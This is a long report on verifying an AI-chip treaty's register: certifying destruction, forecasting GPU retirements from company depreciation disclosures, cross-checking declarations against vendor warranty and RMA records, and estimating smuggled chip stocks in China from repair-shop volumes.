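| Photographs before and after, and any seal number | Showing that nobody substituted another chip |
| Parts removed beforehand and where they went | Tracing boards that someone could use again |
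| Who took the remains | Checking the recycler's own records |

Operators should prepare for a chip's destruction long before they shred it. In *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, Vincent (2026) reports that Linda Li of Re-Teck, a company that handles retired electronics, argues that operators should plan a chip's next use before they first install it. Li is concerned about valuable equipment sitting idle, but the same advice applies to certificates, because the inspector needs the photographs and identifiers from the chip's arrival for comparison.

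A working chip is easier to certify than a broken one. An H100 can sign a random number minutes before it is shredded, which is strong evidence that inspectors have the right chip. For older models that can't do this, staff can at least read the UUID and run a speed test. If the chip is dead, inspectors have to rely on labels, markings and seals.

### Why the operator's word is not enough

An operator could falsely report a working chip as scrapped. The usual way to check a report is to inspect the chip, but genuine scrapping leaves nothing recognizable to inspect. Fragments show that something was shredded, but not which chips they came from or how many chips the operator kept.

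A certificate from a recycler the operator hired is better evidence, but the recycler may have seen only sealed boxes and a list of serial numbers. An operator could buy 50 dead A100s, label them with the serial numbers of 50 working ones and send the dead chips for shredding. The recycler would honestly certify that it had destroyed 50 A100s with those numbers.

The inspectorate therefore has to check the chips before they are destroyed, but it only needs to examine a random sample closely. If 50 packages in a batch of 1,000 were substitutes, comparing 45 random packages with the photographs taken on arrival would give a 90% chance of finding at least one substitute. An inspector should also watch the whole batch go into the shredder, because staff could otherwise remove chips after the check. The chips stay on the account, marked "retired", until they are shredded.

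### Compulsory destruction or supervised resale

A treaty could avoid most of the difficulties of resale by requiring owners to destroy every chip they retired. Each chip's entry would close permanently, and inspectors would have no small owners to visit. The world's total computing power would also grow more slowly, which the treaty's supporters would welcome.

Destroying the GPUs in the eBay listing would waste about $24 million, by ServerNews' estimate. A 40 GB A100 still sold for about $1,900 in March 2026, nearly six years after launch, according to Cao and colleagues. If the example site's H100s sold for the same price at that age, destroying 100,000 of them would cost $190 million. Owners would also have a stronger reason to cheat, because they could get value from a chip they had to shred only by secretly keeping or selling it.

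Compulsory destruction would also take cheap hardware away from people who can't afford anything else. The V100 cluster cost $22,000, while a new server with eight B200s costs about $600,000. Some of those people could rent computing power from a declared data center instead, but they would depend on its prices.

Carbon emissions are a weaker objection to shredding. Making the processor and memory of an 80 GB A100 emits about 32 kilograms of carbon dioxide, based on figures from Cao and colleagues. Running it for a year at its full 400 watts on the average US grid emits about 1.4 tonnes, so nine days of use emit as much as making those parts. The manufacturing estimate leaves out the board and the server. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity. In the tests with the smaller Llama model, a B200 on the US grid caused about a third of the A100's emissions per token. Keeping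 old chips makes more environmental sense where electricity is clean. Shredding still creates electronic waste, which recyclers can reduce but not eliminate.

Supervised resale is probably the better default for H100s and A100s, which are valuable enough to justify the paperwork. Owners could sell them to anyone with an account, and buyers without the staff to keep records could place their chips in a declared facility. If the inspectorate could not keep track of small buyers, it could first require all resold chips to go to declared facilities, and turn to destruction only if that failed.

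Tracking is harder to justify for the cheapest chips. Paying a clerk to fill in one form as long as the NRC's could cost as much as a $60 V100. Batching reports would help, but many owners would rather hand such chips over for destruction than keep reporting them. The inspectorate could make this easy by collecting old chips for free and shredding them in large batches. Anyone could still run a cluster like the one Cao and colleagues built if they declared it.

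## Forecasting replacement from company accounts

An inspectorate that knows roughly when chips are due to retire can spot declarations that show too few or too many retirements. For listed companies, it can make a first estimate of retirement dates from their published accounts, which state how long they expect their servers to last. Companies prepare these figures for investors, and auditors check them, so the evidence comes from outside the treaty system.

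### Depreciation and useful lives

When a company buys a server, it spreads the expense over the server's estimated useful life, which is called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip. If the company estimates a life of eight years instead of four, the same chip adds $5,000 a year to expenses instead of $10,000, so the company reports higher profits for the first four years.

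The next table gives the lives in the annual reports for 2025 (Amazon and Meta) and for the year to June 2026 (Microsoft).

| Company | Life of servers and network equipment | Latest change | Effect on 2025 depreciation | Effect on 2025 net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | 6 to 5 years for some equipment, January 2025 | Up $1.4 billion | Down $1.0 billion |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most equipment | 5 to 5.5 years, January 2025 | Down $2.9 billion | Up $2.6 billion |
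| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | 4 to 6 years, July 2022 | No new change | No new change |

Amazon and Meta changed their estimates on the same day, in opposite directions. Amazon (2026) attributed its change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. A year earlier, it had lengthened the estimated life of its servers from five years to six. Meta (2025) made its change after assessing how long certain servers and network assets would last. It had used four to five years in 2023 and five in 2024, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. The two companies may use their servers differently, but the contrast suggests that a published estimate depends partly on judgement.

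Microsoft (2026) gives a range of server lives so wide that a server bought in 2026 could reach the end of its life anywhere from 2028 to 2032. The company last changed its estimate for servers in 2022, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. In July 2026, Microsoft told investors that it was extending the estimated life of its data center and office buildings from 15 years to 25. An inspector who mistakenly applied the building estimate to the chips inside would expect no retirements for decades.

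### The dispute over how long AI chips last

The investor Michael Burry argues that the big technology companies overestimate how long their chips last. In November 2025 he estimated that the largest of them would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Critics typically put the useful life at about three years, according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026). If they are right, a company that depreciates its chips over six years records half the expense it should in a chip's first three years.

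Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) is also not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable, and finds more fault with the accounting rules. US rules do not require a company to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, so a server's chips can share one life with its chassis. A change to the estimated life also affects only future years. Suppose a company has depreciated a $40,000 chip for two years of a five-year life, leaving $24,000. If it then extends the life to six years, it spreads the $24,000 over the remaining four and charges $6,000 a year instead of $8,000. An outsider who compared only the new charge with the original price might infer a life of nearly seven years.

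The companies' best evidence is that cloud providers have kept old chips in service for a long time. In September 2026, Google Cloud shut down its last P100s, an Nvidia chip from 2016. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 eight years after its launch, and both clouds dropped the older K80 after about seven years. Zeoli points out that none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working. CoreWeave's contracts for A100s run into 2029, when that model will be nine years old.

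These ages are measured from each model's launch, but many of the chips were younger. A V100 that Azure bought in 2020 would have been about five years old when Azure withdrew the model in 2025. High rents for old chips are also weaker evidence than they seem. Rajgopal accepts that a chip that still rents at a good price is clearly useful, but warns that shortages and gluts move prices in a thin market. The 22% rise in H100 rents came during a shortage of newer chips.

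Physical wear seems a minor factor, at least for recent models. The 0.45% replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite comes from Delta. Zeoli gives separate annual rates of 0.36% for Delta's A100s and 0.82% for its H100s, although these are based on only six replaced cards. After Titan, Oak Ridge ran 27,756 V100s for over five years, keeping them busy more than 80% of the time, and only 0.4% recorded a double-bit memory error. On Titan, about 16% of the GPUs installed before 2016 failed with such errors.

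Burry and the companies are arguing mainly about how fast a chip loses its value, but an inspectorate needs to know when the chip leaves its server. A chip could lose most of its earning power in three years, as the critics believe, and still run for eight. Zeoli thinks the hardware outlasts its accounting life but earns most of its money early. An operator short of power may replace working chips much sooner. At 2026 rents and prices, replacing H100s with B200s could pay for itself in under three years. The published life is therefore a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but the inspectorate should expect actual retirements to fall several years before or after it.

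### Forecasting a wave of retirements

To forecast retirements, the inspectorate multiplies each past year's purchases by the share of those chips that should reach retirement in the year it is examining, then adds the results:

retirements in year t = the sum, over every earlier year s, of (chips bought in year s × share retired at age t − s)

Suppose a company bought 20,000 chips in 2023, 40,000 in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025, and installed them promptly. The table shows when they would retire if they all lasted four, five or six years. In the last column, a quarter of each year's purchases retire at four years, half at five and a quarter at six.

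| Year | Four-year life | Five-year life | Six-year life | Mixed lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 2028 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2029 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
| 2030 | 0 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| 2031 | 0 | 0 | 80,000 | 20,000 |

Each extra year of assumed life delays retirements by a year. Because purchases doubled annually, it also halves the number of retirements forecast for 2029, from 80,000 to 40,000 and then to 20,000. The forecast for any single year is therefore very sensitive to the assumed life when a fleet is growing fast. Assuming a mix of lives is more realistic and spreads retirements out, so the largest year has 50,000 instead of 80,000.

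Faults complicate the forecast slightly. At a 5% annual removal rate, about 4,500 of the 20,000 slots filled in 2023 would hold a different chip five years later. Warranty replacements are not new purchases and would normally retire with their server, so the inspectorate should forecast retirements from the server's installation date. It should expect 20,000 chips from that group to retire, but only about 15,500 of them to have serial numbers from the original installation.

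### When the declaration doesn't fit

If the company declared no retirements by the end of 2031, all four forecasts would be wrong by 140,000 chips. The chips might still be running, as the P100s were, and inspectors could check by requesting signed replies from the 2023 and 2024 chips. If many did not reply and nobody could find them, the register would contain many stale entries, and inspectors would have to trace where the chips had gone.

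A large number of early retirements calls for a different check. If the company retired 50,000 chips in 2026, none would be more than about three years old. A defective batch, a closed site or an early upgrade could explain the retirements, and the company should be able to support its explanation with a vendor's diagnosis, a closure plan or orders for new chips. Rajgopal notes that a company's decision to replace chips quickly does not prove the old ones have lost their value. Inspectors should trace these chips most carefully, because young chips are the most useful to a secret site.

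The forecast won't expose cheating that is timed to match it. A company that depreciates its chips over five years could falsely report 20,000 working chips as scrapped in 2028 and fit the expected pattern. The inspectorate would still need certificates of destruction and buyers' entries for every chip, including those retired on schedule.

### Estimating past purchases

Companies disclose the useful lives of their servers more readily than the number of chips they buy. Meta reports a single figure for servers and network assets, which grew from $68.4 billion to $98.0 billion during 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. That figure includes both AI servers and ordinary ones, and the increase is net of retired equipment that Meta removed from its books.

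Spending figures give a wide range of estimates for how many chips a company bought. Microsoft's capital spending was $41 billion in the quarter to June 2026. About two-thirds of that, or roughly $27 billion, went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs. Cao and colleagues estimate that a B200 costs $75,000, including its share of the server. At that price, Microsoft could have bought about 180,000 B200s if AI servers took half of the $27 billion, or about 330,000 if they took 90%. Microsoft does not publish the split, so both shares are guesses.

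Executives sometimes give a more direct clue. In October 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). At that rate, it would install about 2.25 million chips in a year. Those chips would retire around 2031 if they last five years, or 2032 if they last six. Rounding matters here because the difference between 13.5 and 14.5 seconds is about 160,000 chips a year, more than the whole example site has. The figure also doesn't separate Nvidia's chips from Amazon's own designs, which have different speeds.

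Rajgopal used public data to reconstruct Meta's fleet of AI chips. Meta was the easiest choice because it had disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals and did not rent computing power to outsiders. An inspectorate could do the same for each large company and then ask the company to correct the result.

Accounts can also give a rough check on past retirements. Each year's depreciation adds to a running total called accumulated depreciation, and a company subtracts an item's share when it disposes of the item. Microsoft's total rose by about $25.0 billion in the year to June 2026, while it recorded $38.5 billion of depreciation, amortization and other charges. The $13.5 billion difference is a rough upper limit on the depreciation removed from the books with old equipment, because some of the $38.5 billion was for intangible assets such as acquired software. Much of the equipment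 was probably ordinary servers. Still, if a company's accounts showed that it had disposed of billions of dollars of servers but it had declared no retired chips, inspectors would have good reason to ask for details.

### Chips that the accounts miss

Depreciation normally starts when equipment goes into service, so racks waiting in a warehouse for electricity are not yet depreciating. Alphabet, Google's parent, had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of 2025, up from $50.6 billion a year earlier, according to edgar.tools (2026). The figure may include unfinished buildings as well as servers. A forecast that counted from the purchase date would set the retirement date of stored chips too early.

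A company can keep running a chip after its accounting life ends, and because the full cost has already been charged, there is no further depreciation to reduce profits. The chip's entry may also stay in the company's asset ledger, the detailed list behind the published totals, after the chip is gone, because removing an item with no remaining value doesn't change profit. Inspectors could compare the ledger's purchase dates and locations with the chip register, but both lists will probably contain stale entries.

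Leasing can make a chip appear to have been retired when it has only moved to another user. Microsoft includes equipment under finance leases, which resemble purchases, with its own property and depreciates it over the useful life or the lease term, whichever is shorter. It separately lists operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rentals. A server on a three-year lease could therefore leave a company's accounts after three years and be in use by another customer the next day.

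Rented cloud capacity is even harder to track. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $237.67 billion of binding commitments, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its accounts. Most of this was for cloud capacity from other companies and for servers, data centers and other hardware. The rented chips would normally be on the books of the cloud company or its lessor, so an inspectorate that added Meta's rented capacity to the cloud company's fleet would count the same chips twice.

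Company accounts also cover the whole world, whereas each state would declare only the chips on its territory. Amazon could retire 100,000 chips in one country and none in another and still match its global average. The inspectorate would have to add up the declarations for the company's sites in all member states before comparing the total with the forecast, and it would miss any sites outside the agreement.

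State laboratories, armed forces and most private companies do not publish how long they expect their servers to last. For these owners, the inspectorate would at first have to use the figure from a similar listed company and allow a wider margin. Once the register held a few years of installation and retirement dates, the inspectorate could replace that figure with one based on the ages at which chips actually left service, using the Kaplan-Meier method that analysts applied to Titan's failures. If a company kept its hardware for nine years, its forecast would gradually lengthen.

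## Checking declarations against vendor warranty records

A vendor's warranty files can provide a history of individual chips, which company accounts lack. To get a failed H100 replaced, an operator has to tell the vendor which chip failed and where to send the new one, and it has a commercial reason to get both right. An inspectorate could compare those files with the register chip by chip. The vendors' terms are documented practice, while the matching procedure is a proposal.

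### What the files contain

Nvidia has no duty to support a DGX system that the customer has not registered. Under its terms for Enterprise Solution Support and GPU Expert Support, registration includes the installation address where applicable. Nvidia also keeps an "entitlement" for each support contract, with its start and end dates, the account, the product and sometimes the serial number. The checklist for reporting a fault in Nvidia's *Enterprise Support and Services User Guide* includes the serial number, when the fault began and whether it has happened before.

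| Record | What it shows | What creates it |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment list | Serial number, model, date and first buyer | The sale |
| Registration and entitlement | Account, site, start and end of support | Customer registers to get support |
| Change of site | New address | Support terms require notice of a move |
| Support case | Serial number and history of the fault | Customer asks for help |
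| Diagnostic logs | Chips in the server and test results | Vendor wants evidence before approving a return |
| RMA file | RMA number, serial numbers of the returned chip and its replacement | Vendor approves an exchange |
| Change of owner | New owner and country | Sale of the hardware, if the vendor transfers support |

Vendors don't publish the layout of their shipment lists or RMA files, so those two rows are inferred from how sales and exchanges work.

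Customers have a good reason to report a change of site. Nvidia's DGX terms require customers with the four-hour replacement service to report a move, and those who don't will have parts sent to the wrong building. *DELL Hardware Support*, a customer guide from the broadcasting company Lawo, explains that Dell stocks parts for its own four-hour service based on the location it has on record for each system.

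Warranty records are less reliable for changes of owner. Nvidia's support ends when the product passes to another party, so the seller gains nothing by reporting the sale and the buyer has no support to register. Dell lets a new owner take over the warranty but needs the previous owner's details. Its *Multiple Product Transfer* form asks for each server's service tag, the new owner's email address and the countries the server is moving from and to. A resold Dell server may therefore be easier to trace than a resold DGX.

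The logs sent with a warranty claim may reveal more chips than the customer intends. Nvidia's *GPU Debug Guidelines* tell customers to send the output of a bug-report program, and Nvidia's older return guide notes that this output includes data from nvidia-smi, which can list every GPU in the server. A claim for one failed chip could therefore identify all eight chips in its server. If 5,000 claims a year came at random from the example site's 12,500 servers, the logs would cover about 4,100 servers, or a third of the site. However, the operator could edit the files before sending them.

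Customers with Enterprise Solution Support also do a yearly inventory audit with Nvidia, which uses it to bill them for newly bought products and may inspect the site to check the figures. The audits are meant to find hardware that the customer hasn't paid to cover, so they are more likely to find extra chips, which matter more to an inspectorate, than missing ones.

### Matching the two lists

The comparison has seven steps:

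1. Choose a date and take both lists as they stood on that day.
2. Put all serial numbers in the same format. A spreadsheet that reads 0048213 as a quantity will drop the zeros, and the chip will no longer match.
3. Where the vendor recorded only a server, look up the GPUs that shipped in it and update them for every exchange since.
4. Join the lists on the board serial number. If a chip has no match, try its UUID, in case its board has changed.
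5. Compare the site, owner, condition and dates of each matched chip.
6. Set aside differences that a normal delay would explain.
7. Sort the rest into classes, and ask the operator and vendor for their paperwork.

The allowance in step 6 depends on the vendor. Nvidia gives DGX customers ten days to hand over a faulty part, while Super Micro must receive it within 30 days of shipping the replacement.

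Even an honest operator would have many mismatches at first. On the slow timetable for returns, the example site has about 68 faulty chips in transit at any time, and the roughly 100 typing errors expected in its first list would add about 200 mismatches. Software could clear most of these by waiting for deliveries and looking for nearly identical serial numbers.

| Mismatch | What it may mean | Innocent explanations |
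|---|---|---|
| Vendor shipped a chip that nobody declares | Someone diverted it | A seller still has it, or it went to an owner too small to declare |
| Claim comes from an undeclared site | A secret cluster | Customer gave an office address, or the operator forgot to report a move |
| Chip declared destroyed is later serviced | A substitute went into the shredder | Wrong number on the certificate, or an old case that staff closed late |
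| Operator reports a return, but vendor has no receipt | The chip went somewhere else | It is in transit, lost or with a reseller |
| Operator never declared a replacement | A hidden working chip | Late report, or the replacement arrived faulty and went straight back |
| Two sites have the same serial number | Someone copied a chip's identity | Vendor refurbished the chip and sent it to a new owner |

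The operator of a secret site would probably avoid filing warranty claims from that site's address. It could send the failed chips to a declared site and file from there, but the vendor would then receive serial numbers that the declared site had never listed. If the operator gave a listed chip's number instead, the depot would notice the mismatch when it read the number from the returned chip.

A record of service after a chip's reported destruction is harder to explain, because a shredded chip can't be repaired. The inspectorate should ask the depot to hold the chip and compare its processor package with the photographs on the destruction certificate. If only the board matches, somebody may have fitted another processor to it.

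Missing returns can go unnoticed for a long time. Channel Insider's *Cisco Loses Over $10M in Two Cases of Channel Fraud* describes an FBI complaint alleging that a man made 700 service requests to the network equipment maker Cisco under 165 contracts. Cisco sent replacements and got parts back only 11 times. An inspectorate that compared replacements with returns every quarter should notice a gap of that size much sooner.

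The vendor's warranty records can also contain false claims. The IRS, the US tax agency, describes a man named Simon who submitted hundreds of warranty claims to several manufacturers under false identities, typically using legitimate serial numbers. More than 200 succeeded, and the manufacturers shipped him over $1.9 million of merchandise. A claim from an undeclared site could therefore come from a thief who has only a chip's serial number, while the chip is still in its declared slot. Inspectors should check the slot before accusing the operator.

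Smugglers have also altered the serial numbers in servers' operating systems in some cases, according to Business Standard's *US' commerce dept asks Nvidia to probe how chips ended up*. TrendForce reports that some of Super Micro's customers copied the serial numbers of servers containing Nvidia chips onto other servers. Matching declarations against warranty records would expose a copied number if both servers appeared in the records, but not if the original server had gone to a site that never contacted the vendor.

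### What the number of claims can reveal

The inspectorate can also compare the total number of claims with the number it expects. If the example site removed 5% of its chips each year and made one claim for each, it would make about 5,000 claims a year. If chips failed independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation would be √5,000, or about 71, and the annual total would fall between 4,860 and 5,140 in about 19 years out of 20.

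A real site would vary much more, because a bad batch or a hot room can affect many chips at once. One repair can also replace several chips. Lenovo's instructions for its H100 servers allow for replacing either one GPU or the whole baseboard. *GPU Hardware Failure*, a support page from the server builder Exxact, includes a case in which the replacement card was also bad, so one fault led to more than one exchange.

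A simple way to allow for a changing failure rate is:

standard deviation = √(m + (v × m)²)

Here m is the expected number of claims, and v is how much the underlying rate typically varies from year to year, as a share of its average.

| Assumption at the example site | Standard deviation | Range in 19 years out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rate, independent failures | 71 | 4,860 to 5,140 |
| Steady rate, chips always exchanged in eights | 200 chips | 4,610 to 5,390 chips |
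| Rate varies by 10% | 505 | 4,010 to 5,990 |
| Rate varies by 20% | 1,002 | 3,040 to 6,960 |

Under the first assumption, 5,400 claims would be more than five standard deviations above the expected number. If the rate varies by 10%, the same total would be ordinary. Nobody has published a reliable value of v for large AI sites, so an unusual total should lead to questions and never to a finding of cheating.

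Too many warranty claims may mean the operator is reporting working chips as faulty to obtain extra ones. The claims are most suspicious when the operator keeps the old chips under a retention contract. Inspectors could ask the vendor how many returned chips passed its tests, but some normally pass even when the operator is honest. For example, some GPUs passed Exxact's bench tests but kept failing at the customer's site until Exxact replaced them.

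Too few claims can mean that the declared chips aren't there. According to Fortune (2026), the alleged Super Micro smuggling scheme used thousands of dummy servers, which allegedly fooled a US Commerce Department audit. A dummy never develops a GPU fault, so its owner would have no reason to make a claim. Still, the site's total number of claims would be a poor way to detect such a fraud. If someone diverted 1,000 of the example site's chips, the expected number of claims would fall by only 50, which is less than one standard deviation even on the most favorable assumption.

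Looking at smaller groups works better. If failures are independent, the chance that a group makes no claims at all is:

chance of no claims = e^(−expected claims)

At the example site's rate, the operator of a hall with 1,000 running H100s should file about 50 warranty claims a year, so a year with none would be practically impossible. Even at Delta's replacement rate of 0.45%, the hall would average 4.5 claims a year, and the chance of none would be about 1%. The operator could have an innocent reason for filing no claims, such as repairing from its own spares. A cheating operator could also avoid having a hall with no claims by taking a few chips from every hall.

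This check would not have caught the dummies while they were in storage. The buyer was supposed to be keeping its servers in a warehouse, and unpowered servers rarely lead to warranty claims. The check would have become useful only after the buyer declared the servers installed and running.

### Chips missing from the files

Warranty records become less complete as chips age and their support expires, and owners are most likely to resell old chips. According to Nvidia's datasheet, a new DGX system comes with three years of support, and customers can buy four or five years at the start or renew later. An H100 system that shipped in mid-2023 with the standard contract would have lost support in mid-2026 unless the owner renewed. Nvidia eventually stops offering support or renewals for a product.

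Operators that repair their own machines also leave fewer warranty records, because a technician can fit one of the operator's spare modules without telling the vendor. Nvidia's DGX terms exclude damage caused by anyone else's repairs, so an unauthorized repair may prevent later claims. When the vendor waives a return or sells a contract that lets the operator keep failed parts, the vendor's records will show a replacement but no returned chip, and inspectors will have to find the old chip at the site.

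When GPUs are sold through server builders, their warranty records are split among several companies. Customers request replacement GPUs from the builder, not from Nvidia, and Super Micro's *RMA Submit Request Requirements* recommends that end users contact their distributor or reseller. Nvidia may know only which builder bought the chip, the builder may know only the reseller, and the reseller knows the customer. The inspectorate would need records from all three. Invoice numbers could help connect them, since ASUS asks for one with each warranty request. For GPUs in Dell servers, the support logs identify a failed chip by its own serial number, so inspectors can match the chip itself as well as the server's tag.

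Google is both the vendor and the operator of the TPUs in its data centers, so its repair records are no more independent than its declaration. Records from the factories that make and package the chips would be a better check, though they would show only how many chips Google received, not what happened to them later. Chips that get no vendor support, such as those smuggled into China, leave no warranty record after the original sale.

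A vendor's home government may also be able to influence its records. China would therefore have reason to doubt Nvidia's records of chips in American data centers, as would the United States with a Chinese maker's records of chips in China. Each state could ask for shipping records from suppliers in other countries. Without those, the inspectorate should treat a domestic vendor's records as part of the state's own declaration.

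### Getting vendors to share their records

Vendors would resist handing over files that reveal their customers, sales volumes and failure rates. Rivals would like to see all three, and a high failure rate could put off buyers. Diagnostic logs may also reveal what software a customer runs. Dell promises on its transfer form not to share customers' information with anyone, so national laws would have to require vendors to disclose the files and probably limit who could read them.

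Vendors also have mixed incentives to look for cheating, because they might expose their own paying customers. Government pressure can make them look harder. Nvidia sent inspectors to customers in Asia and cut its list of authorized buyers there by more than half after pressure from Washington, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. Nvidia also asked Dell and Super Micro to make spot checks, but TrendForce reports that five people involved in smuggling claimed to have evaded Super Micro's inspections. A treaty should therefore require the original records rather than accept a vendor's assurance that it has checked its customers.

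The inspectorate doesn't need to read every record. A technique called private set intersection can compare two lists without revealing most of their contents, and a version for chips could work as follows:

1. The operator and vendor each choose a secret number, a and b.
2. Each uses the same hash function to turn every serial number into a large number, h. It raises h to the power of its secret number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by an agreed large prime, which makes the step infeasible to reverse.
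3. They exchange the scrambled lists, and each applies its own secret number to the other's list without changing the order.
4. Both send the doubly scrambled lists to the inspectorate, which looks for values that appear on only one.

The method works because the order of the two secret numbers makes no difference:

(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a

The same chip therefore has the same final value on both lists. If entry 4,017 on the operator's list has no match, the inspectorate asks the operator to reveal only that entry. The operator and vendor learn nothing about each other's serial numbers except how many there are.

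Each class of mismatch needs its own pair of lists. Every replacement the vendor shipped should appear among the chips the operator declared, so the inspectorate would ask about any that are missing. It would also compare chips destroyed before the quarter began with chips the vendor serviced during the quarter, and any match would need an explanation.

Scrambling the serial numbers makes typing errors harder to fix, because two numbers that differ by one digit produce completely different values. Staff should scan the numbers and correct any errors before the comparison. The operator or vendor could also leave a chip off its list, so inspectors would still need to check some original records at both companies. With only a few vendors, it may be simpler to have an accounting firm compare the lists in a secure room and report only the mismatches. Scrambling would be most useful where rival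 states could not agree on a firm.

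## Estimating stocks from unofficial repair in China

Owners of chips that reached China in breach of US export rules can't make warranty claims, so many of these chips go to independent repair shops when they fail. If an inspectorate knew how many chips the shops repaired and how often a chip needed repair, it could estimate how many were in use. The published figures are good enough to show how the calculation works, but the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

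### The repair shops

About a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced Nvidia chips by July 2025, according to a Reuters investigation published by BNN Bloomberg as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*. The count came from two of the companies, both in Shenzhen, which said they mainly repaired H100s, along with A100s and other models. The United States barred sales of the H100 and A100 to China in September 2022, before the H100 launched.

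The owners of the larger firm had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before they took on AI chips in late 2024. They then set up a separate company for this work. It repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, depending on the fault. The other firm switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025. It can repair up to 200 a month, for about 10% of a GPU's original price. The usual services are software testing, fan repair, finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts.

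The larger firm advertises a test room with space for 256 servers, where staff imitate a customer's data center to check that a repair has worked. If filled with eight-GPU servers, the room would hold 2,048 chips, and the draft treaty would treat the shop as a covered cluster. The room's size is weak evidence of how many chips the firm repairs. At 500 chips a month, or about 16 a day, the room would fill only if each chip stayed for four months. If each faulty chip arrived in its own eight-GPU server, the room would fill in 16 days.

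Buying, selling and repairing these chips is legal in China, but Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products there. Nvidia told Reuters that only it and its authorized partners could provide the support customers need, and that using restricted products without it was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has kept to that position, saying in April 2026 that it gave diverted systems no service or support, according to *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026). The demand for repairs suggests that many owners run these chips without Nvidia's support.

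### What has changed since 2025

US rules now allow some chip sales to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced case-by-case review of exports to China of the H200 and less advanced chips. Under the rule published in the Federal Register, the chips must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must certify that American supply is sufficient and that the recipient has adequate security. An independent US laboratory must also test the chips' performance. The H100 and A100 are less advanced than the H200, so an exporter could probably apply to sell them too. Approval would not legalize chips that smugglers had already brought into China, and the more powerful B300 remains restricted.

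China has been slower to let the chips in. In July 2026, officials told leading AI companies that they could apply to buy H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). The total might be under 200,000. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, a tenth of what the United States would let each of them buy. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the chips outside the mainland and said they could use them in Hong Kong, according to The Standard. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, awaiting shipment to the mainland (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

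These chips show why a treaty has to define each state's territory for the register. Hong Kong is outside the mainland's customs border, but US export controls treat it as part of China, as Morrison Foerster note. If China's declaration covered only the mainland and nobody filed a separate one for Hong Kong, 600,000 chips would be missing from the register.

Restricted chips have become scarcer and more expensive. Traders blamed US investigations and stricter controls in Taiwan and Malaysia, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*. An eight-GPU B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and over 8 million ($1.1 million) by June 2026. By December, sellers quoted $3 million but had none in stock, so buyers who wanted hardware immediately had to take H200s, H100s or even A100s, according to 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*.

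Higher GPU prices make more repairs worthwhile. The A100 servers that James reported had tripled in price by June cost up to $82,000. If each held eight GPUs, that is about $10,000 per GPU, including its share of the server. Elsewhere, a second-hand 40 GB A100 cost about $1,900. At the shops' 2025 repair prices, few owners would repair a $1,900 chip, but most would repair a $10,000 one. The number of repairs in China may therefore have risen since 2025 even if the number of chips has not.

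### From repairs to a stock of chips

If the number of chips and their failure rate are steady, the calculation is simple:

chips in use = repairs per year × average years between repairs

At full capacity, the two firms would repair 700 chips a month, or 8,400 a year. The industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. The firms' customers would then have between 16,800 and 42,000 chips. Even 16,800 chips would be enough to fill 16 secret sites of 1,000 chips each, a size that intelligence services might miss.

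The next table changes one assumption at a time. Apart from the first row, the inputs are illustrative.

| Assumption | Repairs a year | Chips, if repaired every 2 years | Chips, if repaired every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms work at full capacity | 8,400 | 16,800 | 42,000 |
| Both work at half capacity | 4,200 | 8,400 | 21,000 |
| One repair in five only redoes a failed repair | 6,720, without the repeats | 13,440 | 33,600 |
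| Owners send only half of their failed chips for repair | 8,400 | 33,600 | 84,000 |
| Ten other firms repair 50 chips a month each | 14,400 | 28,800 | 72,000 |
| Ten other firms repair 200 chips a month each | 32,400 | 64,800 | 162,000 |

"Up to 500" describes a good month or the most that the staff could handle, so 8,400 is an upper limit for these two firms. The total for China could be higher, because about ten other firms are uncounted and some owners may repair their own chips. Nobody has published enough to say whether any overcount for the two firms is larger than the number of repairs left out. Tax records could help show whether the larger firm reaches 500 repairs a month. At its stated prices, that many repairs would bring in 5 to 10 million yuan, and much lower sales would mean that it was working below capacity.

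The interval between repairs is even less certain. An interval of two to five years means 20–50% of chips need repair each year, at least four times the example site's removal rate. The same 8,400 repairs would imply 168,000 chips at a rate of 5% a year, and nearly 1.9 million at the Delta supercomputer's replacement rate of 0.45%. The rates differ partly because Delta's figure counts replaced cards, while the shops also fix fans and test software. The chips in China may also fail more often, since some have run around the clock for years. But repairers see mostly broken chips, so they could easily underestimate how long a typical chip lasts.

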